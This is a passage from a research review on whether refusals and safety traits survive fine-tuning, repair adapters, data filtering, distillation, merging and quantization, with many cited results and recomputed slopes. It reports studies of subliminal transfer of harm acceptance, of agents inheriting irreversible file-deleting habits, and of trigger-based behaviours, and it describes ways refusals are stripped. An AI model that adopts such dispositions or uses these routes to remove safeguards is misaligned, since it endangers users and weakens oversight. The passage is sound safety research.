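The original developer can make refusals harder to lose, but later remedies depend on people who may have no interest in using them.

| Remedy | Who must apply it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Natural safety responses | Original developer | Control of safety training |
| Filtered pretraining data | Original developer | Control of pretraining |
| Limits on updates | Whoever fine-tunes the model | Usually the weights from before and after safety training |
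| Repair adapters | Whoever releases the fine-tuned model | A compatible adapter and some safety examples |

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, safety training and data curation require large datasets, substantial computing power and access to the training process. Most downstream developers lack these, so methods that need fewer resources matter to them.

SafeLoRA limits what a finished adapter can change. As *Safe LoRA* (2024) explains, the method subtracts the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get a matrix V for each layer. It then builds the projection

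C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and uses it to keep only the part of the adapter's update that lies in the space V defines. The developer needs both sets of weights and has to choose a similarity threshold, which *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned between 0.1 and 1.0. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a softer version that shrinks the other parts of the update instead of discarding them.

Ponkshe and colleagues' results weaken the case for this approach, because V may contain general learning as well as safety. Springer and colleagues add that a fixed projection will miss sensitive directions that change during training. SafeLoRA still helps somewhat. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other methods on models fine-tuned for text classification and yes/no reading questions. The table gives the average rates of harmful responses on two safety tests.

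| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.4% | 43.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| With SafeLoRA | 40.6% | 52.2% |
| With SafeMERGE, which merges in safer layers | 37.8% | 42.0% |
| With SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety module | 36.8% | 41.2% |
| With SafeGene, a reusable repair adapter | 33.8% | 32.0% |

SafeLoRA reversed more than half of the loss in the larger model but less than a quarter in the smaller one. Accuracy on the new tasks changed little with any method. The comparison may favor SafeGene, because its inventors ran the other methods with default settings.

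### Repairing each new version

SafeGene is meant for developers who update a model repeatedly. Its builder weakens a copy of a safe model, trains an adapter to restore the lost behavior, and keeps the layers that respond most to harmful prompts. For each new fine-tuned model, a developer adds this adapter and uses a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer that sets the strength of the repair.

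Across five models, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning and fell to 28.4% after repair. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, repair lowered the rate from 43% to 32% according to the main judge, while a second judge rated 80 of 2,400 answers (3.3%) harmful before repair and 11 after. The two judges' rates for the fine-tuned models therefore differ more than tenfold. Wang, Kou and colleagues recommend checking repaired models for over-refusal.

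The original models' harmful rates in these results ranged from 23 to 41%, which is enough variation to estimate a rough parent–offspring slope. Regressing the fine-tuned models' rates on their parents' gives a slope of 1.2 (standard error 0.4) before repair and 0.9 (standard error 0.6) after. Safer parents seem to have had safer offspring, but excluding GLM-4-9B, the safest parent, lowers the slope before repair to 0.6, and three of the five parents are Qwen models.

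Repair works less reliably on adapters made by other people. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested an automatic method that rewrites an adapter's weights to restore safety. The method nearly eliminated harmful answers in the experimenters' own models. On adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, the rate of harmful answers fell by 14.3 points on average, and the effect on individual adapters ranged from a 47-point fall to a 6-point rise. An adapter published to remove refusals still gave harmful answers to 42% of requests after repair, down from 80%.

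A platform could run such a repair on every upload, so that careless developers wouldn't need to do anything. This would not stop someone who wants an unsafe model, because they could fine-tune the repaired version again.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data doesn't depend on later developers' cooperation. Derivatives inherit the gap in the parent's knowledge, so one that stops refusing still can't explain what it never learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes it as extremely hard to remove a capability after a model has learned it.

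*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the data-filtering experiment on biological threats described earlier. A list of suspicious terms flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The stricter filter removed all of them, while another version used a small classifier to keep some harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

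Developers can also actively suppress a subject during pretraining, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made a model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers, their one-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model trained on filtered text without those steps.

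The same experiment shows a drawback of this approach, because medical knowledge is useful to many people. Filtering whole documents can also remove good material along with a few dangerous passages, which is one reason to filter individual tokens instead.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped, but none of their defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt. Filtering also can't replace refusals for harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing a threatening message, and it can't protect models that developers have already released.

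## What a student model takes from its teacher in distillation

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's refusals and may lose them. A distilled student that refuses dangerous requests may have got this behavior from its teacher or from its own starting model. Comparing the student with its starting model shows what distillation changed. An experimenter has to compare students of different teachers to find out whether the choice of teacher mattered.

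### Sampled text and output probabilities

A developer can train the student on the words the teacher picked or on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. With sampled text, the student's error at each position is

−ln p_student(the word the teacher picked).

When the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities, the error is the KL divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same measure to predict forgetting.

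With unlimited randomly sampled text, training on the teacher's text would teach a student the same thing as training on its output probabilities, because each word would appear in proportion to its probability. A limited sample can leave out rare outputs. Suppose tampering raises the chance that a teacher opens an ordinary answer with "Sorry" from 0.001% to 0.1%. A student trained on 3,000 sampled answers will see about three such openings, while a student trained on the probabilities will see the increase in all 3,000 answers. Output probabilities therefore give the student more information about the teacher, including traits that nobody meant to pass on.

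In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it. These scores still contain information about the teacher.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. The preference for owls that survived ten generations of number lists is an example. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, note that the transfer is reliable mainly when teacher and student share a base model.

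A short calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any given text, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

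Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Any text on which the outputs differ therefore pulls the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the text is about. If the student has a different base, its J is different too, and the guarantee disappears. The calculation holds only for small changes, and it doesn't show how much of a particular trait will pass.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. It found that when a teacher's activations had been shifted in a fixed direction, its students always learned that shift. How much a student's behavior changed depended on how strongly the shift affected behavior when the experimenters applied it directly. This could explain why Vo and colleagues' probe gave positive readings in a lineage that never came to prefer owls.

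According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. Training on ordinary prose may need far fewer, since a teacher's traits can show up in many more ways in prose than in a list of numbers.

### Teachers with weakened refusals

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of caution passes to its students. They weakened the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to five graded degrees. Each weakened version and the unmodified models answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained a separate student on each set of answers, using an adapter on a model from the teacher's family. The table shows how often teachers and students responded harmfully to 100 dangerous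 requests, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Weakening of the teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student | Llama-2 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Level 1 | 5% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Level 2 | 23% | 12% | 14% | 1% |
| Level 3 | 59% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| Level 4 | 83% | 41% | 94% | 25% |
| Level 5 | 92% | 60% | 97% | 33% |

The students of unmodified teachers stayed almost as safe as their teachers, so harmless fine-tuning can't explain the high rates at the bottom of the table.

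König and colleagues report the share of each teacher's deterioration that its student took on, which reached 61% for Qwen2.5 and 32% for Llama-2. They didn't fit a parent–offspring slope, but we can calculate one from their figures. For Qwen2.5, the products of the teachers' and students' deviations from their averages add up to 4,039, and the squares of the teachers' deviations add up to 7,611. The slope is 4,039/7,611, or about 0.53, with a standard error of 0.08. For Llama-2, it is 2,872/9,646, or about 0.30, with a standard error of 0.05. A ten-point difference between teachers therefore corresponded to a difference of about five points between Qwen2.5 students and three points between Llama-2 students.

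These slopes describe a dose-response relationship, as in a trial that gives six doses of a drug to one strain of mouse. Estimating heritability across a population would require teachers that differ as real models do, including in their base models, training data and developers. The six teachers in each family are a single model at six settings that König and colleagues chose, and that choice largely determines how much of the variance among students the teachers account for. Teachers account for 92% of the variance among the Qwen2.5 students, but they would account for almost none if all six had harmful-response rates of 4 or 5%. Each teacher also had only one student, so the data can't separate the teacher's influence from random variation between training runs.

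The slope also depends on the range of doses, because the relationship is curved. Among teachers that gave harmful answers to fewer than half the requests, the slope is only 0.30 for Qwen2.5 and 0.06 for Llama-2. Most teachers that developers would knowingly use are probably in this range. König and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 has a threshold below which students stay safe. Part of the curve may come from the floor at 0%, since the full-range slopes are closer together on the log-odds scale, at 0.54 and 0.43.

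The experiment also lacks a control in which the teachers are disturbed just as strongly in a way unrelated to refusals, so it can't rule out that damaged text in general weakens a student's refusals. This is a particular concern for the last Llama-2 teacher, whose outputs were degenerate 19% of the time.

### Benchmark knowledge and a conditional refusal

Whether a trait passes from teacher to student can depend on the form of training the developer uses. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 and Gemma teachers one of two hidden properties. Some teachers had trained on questions from a science benchmark, either GPQA (graduate level) or ARC (school level). Others refused any request that contained a trigger (a particular word, number or set of words) and otherwise behaved normally.

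Each student trained on about 3,000 examples, which were either lists of numbers or answers to general questions in the Dolly dataset. For both kinds of data, some students trained on sampled text and others on output probabilities. None of the data was meant to teach the hidden property.

Students of GPQA-trained teachers improved on GPQA in 15 of 16 combinations of student and training method. Students trained on sampled text hardly picked up the conditional refusal. Across all triggers, they refused 0 to 5.5% of triggered requests, about as often as before distillation. When students trained on the teacher's output probabilities for the Dolly questions, the rate reached 85.5%.

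The raw scores don't show what share of each property passed from teacher to student, so the next table divides each student's change by its teacher's change. It covers only students the same size as their teachers and, among the triggers, only the one that passed best.

| Property and model | Numbers, sampled | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, sampled | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
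| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| GPQA, Gemma-4B | 6% | −1% | 19% | 19% |
| ARC, Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 42% | 62% | 64% |
| Conditional refusal, Qwen3-1.7B | 1% | 9% | 3% | 70% |
| Conditional refusal, Gemma-4B | 1% | 1% | 0% | 85% |

Students trained on the teacher's sampled text inherited its benchmark knowledge better than its refusal behavior, while those trained on its output probabilities for ordinary answers inherited the refusal behavior better. Testing only one method would therefore lead to the wrong general conclusion about which property is easier to inherit.

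Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often each property affects the teacher's output. Training on a benchmark changes the teacher's word choices in many places, while the conditional refusal barely changes them unless the trigger appears. The refusal transferred to the student best when the trigger was made of words common in the distillation data, which fits this explanation.

The evidence on GPQA is weak. The test has 198 questions, so a three-point gain means about six more correct answers. In a control experiment, a Qwen3-0.6B student gained 3.5 points from the number lists of a teacher trained on GPQA, but it also gained 2.0 points from those of a teacher that had never trained on it. The evidence on ARC is stronger. Number lists from the ARC-trained teacher raised the same student's score from 50.0% to 56.3%, while lists from the untrained teacher lowered it to 47.4%.

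Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC. Their teacher's own score fell from 89.4% to 88.6% when it trained on ARC, so a simple explanation is that it had nothing new to pass on. Mansurov and colleagues suggest a less simple one, that the students were already near the ceiling.

Most of these results come from a single training run. The conditional-refusal students were also trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all their weights, and Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappears under this method. The refusal may therefore have failed to pass through number lists partly because of the training method, as well as because of the trait.

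### Harm avoidance can pass along with skill

Tang and Yen's experiment is the best evidence that distillation can pass on a safety trait and a capability together. They used 22 short scenarios to train some versions of Qwen3-32B to be more willing to accept harm to people and others to be less willing. In one scenario, a system would have to go offline for a safety patch. The harm-avoiding version learned to take it offline, and the harm-accepting version learned to keep it running and patch it later.

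These two teachers and the unmodified model then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly, so that wrong answers could not identify the teacher. They trained three students from different base models on the remaining answers.

They measured harm avoidance with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher took the safer option in 24.9% of cases, the unmodified teacher in 50.6% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The table shows the students' rates. Its last column is the slope of the students' rates against the teachers' rates, calculated from the three teachers.

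| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 0.79 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 0.41 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.72 |

All three students followed their teachers, although none had the same base model as its teacher. A before-and-after test could easily have missed this, because even the harm-accepting teacher left Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B slightly more careful than before distillation. Its influence shows only in comparison with the other teachers, whose students became much more careful.

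The effect was weaker, and nearly absent in one student, when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The slopes were 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.21 for Ministral-8B and 0.01 for Granite-4.1-8B. Tang and Yen don't know why the effect was weaker. Their teachers, like König and colleagues', are all engineered versions of one model, so these are also dose-response slopes.

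The results with Qwen3 teachers held up when Tang and Yen retrained two of the students with new random seeds. The gap between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers ranged from 19 to 28 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17 to 24 points for Granite-4.1-8B.

Skill transferred less consistently than harm avoidance. On science questions similar to the training data but held out from it, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.5% to between 55 and 58%, depending on the teacher, and Ministral-8B rose from 38.6% to between 44 and 47%. Granite-4.1-8B started at 60.2% and gained at most four points, which was not statistically significant. None of the three improved significantly on GPQA, a harder test of the same subjects.

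The students' refusals of dangerous requests showed no consistent pattern by teacher, but the Qwen3 teachers barely differed in how often they refused. Each complied with about 5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, so the result is not evidence that students don't inherit refusals from their teachers.

### Where the signal is

Tang and Yen looked for the places in the text where the two modified Qwen3 teachers would have chosen different next words. These places made up only about 2% of positions and often fell on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When training skipped them, the gap between the two teachers' students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Skipping an equal number of random positions didn't shrink either gap meaningfully. Skill on the held-out questions did not change significantly.

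Other attempts to remove the signal were less successful. A gap remained even after a different model paraphrased all the answers. On-policy distillation, in which the teachers only scored text that the students wrote, also passed on the disposition, though less strongly. Granite students chose the safer option 33.4% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one.

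Later preference optimization made every student tested more harm-avoiding, but it didn't close the gap. With general safety data, the Granite student of the unmodified teacher reached 72.5% harm avoidance, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher reached 65.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data instead lowered the same two students' harm avoidance to 7.6% and 4.1%. A developer who plans to add safety training afterward therefore still has a reason to care which teacher they use.

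### Unsafe habits passed between agents

Habits of action can also pass between AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts when it could have taken a reversible step. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

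On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of that increase was unrelated to the teacher's habit of choosing destructive actions. Students of a control teacher, which wrote the same kind of short plans calling for immediate action but preferred reversible actions, still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

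In a more realistic test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands actually ran. Students of the destructive teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the original model. The students lost little skill. Their general knowledge scores fell from 68.4% to 65.7%, and their school math scores rose from 70.4% to 73.2%.

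The average of 35.5% comes from three training runs with very different results: 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Transfer was weaker to a student with a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average but fell to 3.6% in one run. Someone who tested only one student could conclude that the habit transfers strongly or not at all, depending on the run.

Students can also inherit cautious habits. Students of the control teacher took a reversible action on 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. They may have learned this by ordinary imitation, because the filter removed mentions of deletion from the training text but left the reversible actions in.

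Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit this behavior at all. This agrees with Mansurov and colleagues' result for sampled text, though the teacher had learned the behavior only weakly.

### Distilled models that developers have released

Released distilled models have teachers that nobody designed to differ in one trait. The best-known examples are the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on text from R1. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the R1-distilled ones were consistently less safe overall than the models they came from.

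The size of the loss varied by model. Under one type of adversarial prompt, the harmful-response rate rose from 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 58.6% for its distilled version. Distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted these prompts better than the original models. Some starting models had also never been trained as chat assistants, so distillation had less refusal behavior to remove.

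In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared two distillation methods on the same base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek's method trains the student only on text from the teacher. The method used by the company behind the Cogito models also corrects the student on text it writes itself, according to Deniz and colleagues.

The largest change was in capability. On language tasks with slightly altered wording, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after DeepSeek's distillation, but only moderately after Cogito's. Qwen2.5-14B's score also collapsed with DeepSeek's method but improved with Cogito's. Deniz and colleagues argue that a student trained only on its teacher's text becomes overconfident, so small changes in wording can flip its answers.

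Overconfidence alone seems unlikely to produce a score of 2.6. The tasks include judging whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing, and guessing would get at least a third right. A model that scores far below that is probably not giving answers in a format the test can score. Deniz and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. A later R1-distilled model based on Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 on the same tasks, so this kind of distillation does not always make scores collapse.

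Safety fell much less. On the study's combined test of responses to harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.6 and its R1-distilled version scored 73.4. Llama's high score suggests that Deniz and colleagues tested Meta's chat version. If DeepSeek started from the version without chat training, both tested models descend from that version, and the gap shows that the distilled model failed to acquire refusals rather than that it lost them.

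The updated version of R1 scored 97.4 on this test, and the Qwen3-8B student distilled from it scored 88.8, or 91% of its teacher's level. A capable and fairly safe teacher can therefore produce a noticeably less safe student, even when the developer isn't trying to remove refusals. These are single models from one company, though, so they aren't enough to tell whether safer teachers generally have safer students.

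### Broad traits and narrow ones

Like Mansurov and colleagues' conditional refusal, an ordinary refusal appears only with certain prompts. A safe teacher's math solutions contain almost no refusals, so a student trained on them depends on the refusal behavior of its own starting model, which the training may weaken. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this weakening in several model families after distillation on harmless instructions.

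*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes repairing a fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals by including harmful prompts in the distillation data. The student matches the original safe model's probabilities on those prompts and the fine-tuned model's probabilities on ordinary tasks.

A student can become less safe after training on a teacher's mostly safe responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three students on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 adversarial prompts in ten languages. The teacher's harmful-response rate was 3.1%. In the main run, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama-3-8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%, though the last rise was not statistically significant. The students' scores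 on school math also fell by 5 to 8 points.

A judge model classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as borderline, including careful discussions of a sensitive subject. Leaving these responses out of the training data reduced the damage to safety and in some cases reversed it. The students may therefore have picked up the teacher's willingness to engage with sensitive subjects without its judgment about where to stop.

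These experiments suggest that a student is more likely to pick up a trait if it affects more of the teacher's outputs. A willingness to accept harm can affect word choices even in a physics solution, so it can pass through ordinary text. A rule that applies only to certain prompts is unlikely to pass unless the training data includes those prompts or exposes the teacher's full probabilities. General reasoning likewise passes more easily than a rarely needed fact, because every worked solution shows reasoning and the fact may never come up. Distillation on ordinary tasks can therefore favor capabilities over refusals, but it doesn't always favor them over safety traits in general. For example, Granite-4.1-8B took on more of its Qwen3 teachers' harm avoidance than of their scientific skill.

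This explanation is plausible but mostly fitted to results researchers already had. A better test could use Tang and Yen's method of counting the positions where two teachers would choose different words. An experimenter could count these positions for several safety traits and capabilities before any distillation, then check whether traits with higher counts have steeper slopes from teacher to student.

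## Capabilities and safeguards after merging, quantization and pruning

Merging, quantization and pruning change a model's weights by arithmetic, usually without further training. Without new training examples, they can't overwrite a refusal as fine-tuning can, but they can still damage refusals, skills or both.

### A child with two parents

The simplest merge averages the parents' weights:

θ_child = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

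Developers often describe merges with task vectors instead. A task vector is what fine-tuning added to a model's weights, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. For two models fine-tuned from the same base,

θ_child = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂.

If λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, this is the same as the weighted average. Developers can also choose other values. A negative λ subtracts what a fine-tune added. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting the task vector of safety training can turn a safe model back into an unaligned one.

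An equal average keeps half of each task vector, but it needn't keep half of each trait. Half an update may be enough to preserve nearly all of a behavior, or too little to preserve any of it. To find out how traits combine, an analyst can regress the child's score on the weighted mean of its parents' scores,

child = a + b × (w₁ × parent₁ + w₂ × parent₂),

and then on each parent separately,

child = a + b₁ × parent₁ + b₂ × parent₂.

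If a trait blends in proportion to the weights, b is 1, b₁ equals w₁ and b₂ equals w₂. Biologists can enter mothers as the first parent and fathers as the second. The parents of a merged model have no natural order, so the analyst needs a rule, such as always entering the safer parent first.

The second regression can show that children take after only one parent, which the first one can hide. Suppose the safer parents in four equal merges refuse 90, 90, 70 and 70% of dangerous requests, and the less safe parents refuse 90, 50, 50 and 30%. Suppose also that each child refuses exactly as often as its less safe parent. The slope on the parents' average is 1.4, which looks like strong inheritance from both. The separate slopes are 0 for the safer parent and 1 for the less safe one.

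### Whether one unsafe parent outweighs a safe one

An unsafe parent model can compromise the safety of a merged model. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024).

Choudhary and colleagues' own experiment had the opposite result. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They then merged the two copies in equal proportions, using four methods. The table shows the results for two of those methods, along with the average of the parents' scores.

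| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Parent trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two parents | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The grading parent refused almost no jailbreaks, yet the merged models refused nearly as many as the safer parent. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between the two parents' updates. In every layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading one. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, so the refusal vector supplied about 95% of the squared length of their sum. DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some changes and settles conflicts in favor of the larger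 ones, shifts the result further toward the larger update.

The size of the refusal parent's weight changes can't fully explain the loss of grading skill. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained that parent on about as many examples as the grading parent, large weight changes became much rarer. The linear merge then refused 58.8% of jailbreaks but still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Halving the grading update may have been enough to destroy the skill. Merging the grading parent with the original Gemma could test this. Refusals may also hide some of the skill, since a model that refuses a prompt doesn't grade it. That would help explain why accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

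This result comes from one pair of parents and one small base model, and the lost skill is itself related to safety, but it shows that an unsafe parent doesn't always dominate. Plausibly, the parent with the larger update tends to dominate, whether or not it is safe. An experimenter could test this by scaling the task vectors to equal length before merging.

### Merging a model with its own ancestor

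Developers can also merge a fine-tuned model with the version it came from, which weakens safeguards if that earlier version had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in proportions from 10 to 90%. Scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base models' level, roughly 43 to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62%.

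That is a fairly clear case of a safeguard weakening while a dangerous capability remains. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the base model is already public and any merge must be at least as safe. But a merge could keep the chat model's ability to follow instructions and lose its refusals, which would make it more useful to a malicious user than the base model.

Merging a fine-tuned model with a safer ancestor can restore safety lost in fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* found that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task, without extra safety data. Thakkar (2024) reports a similar result in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*. Adding an alignment vector to Llama 3 models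 specialized in medicine and finance made them substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of their specialty.

Safety-aware merging can therefore shift the balance toward the safe parent. However, *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), which studied ways to shorten the reasoning of language models, found that the safety of merged models with 8 billion weights varied substantially with the merging strategy. None of these studies varied the safety of both parents across many merges, so the separate slopes b₁ and b₂ remain unknown.

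### How rounding works

Quantization to b bits allows 2ᵇ values for each weight. In the simplest method, these are evenly spaced between the smallest and largest weight in a small group. The gap between neighboring values is

s = (w_max − w_min)/(2ᵇ − 1),

and rounding to the nearest value changes a weight by at most s/2. For a group of weights between −0.15 and 0.15:

| Bits | Allowed values | Gap | Largest error |
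|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

Each bit removed in quantization roughly doubles the rounding error. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to decide how to round. GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's activations.

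### Capability and safety at each precision

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) is an early broad comparison of models with 13 billion weights before and after compression. It measured general knowledge and eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, fairness, privacy and ethics. At 8 bits, every score stayed within 3 points of the original model's. At 4 bits, Llama 2 Chat lost less than 5 points on every measure, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with the quantization method AWQ and to 76.3 with another, GPTQ.

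Knowledge and safety diverged at 3 bits. With AWQ, knowledge fell by only 3 points but fairness fell by about 10. With GPTQ, knowledge fell by about 8 points and the toxicity score by about 50. The 3-bit GPTQ model responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, although its system prompt included an instruction to avoid toxic content. It also stopped giving answers in the requested format, so Hong and colleagues suspect that it had lost the ability to follow instructions. If so, part of the loss of safety was a loss of capability that the knowledge test didn't measure.

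In newer results, the break occurs at different precisions for different methods. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared text quality and refusals in 45 quantized versions of six models, each with at most about 7 billion weights. The formats whose names begin with Q come from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The last column shows the number of versions whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than about 2 points.

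| Format | Bits | Versions | Largest change in refusals, either direction | Refusals fell, quality held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 | 2 |

Two 4-bit formats reduced refusals far more than the 2-bit format did. In the most extreme case, GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points while the model's quality score rose by 8. The 68-point drop and the last column of the table use a different refusal score from the fourth column. A second judge model relabeled 11,470 answers and confirmed all the cases in which refusals fell and quality held.

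However, Kadadekar's quality scores are a weak measure of capability, because the main one measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Quantization is unlikely to make a model much more capable, so an 8-point rise probably reflects a change in style or length. The results show that someone who checks only text quality can miss a large loss of refusals, but they don't show that reasoning or knowledge was preserved equally well.

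### The same number of bits, opposite effects

Rounding can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small models in two settings. In one, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, and the model continued from there. In the other, the model received a jailbreak prompt and generated the whole reply. The table shows how simple 4-bit rounding changed harmful compliance and how much it raised perplexity on the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

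| Model | Perplexity | Compliance, opening supplied | Compliance, own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +15% | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +4% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +15% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. By Kaya's own labels, the rise for Qwen2.5-3B was larger, at 19 points, but with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The Llama model's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

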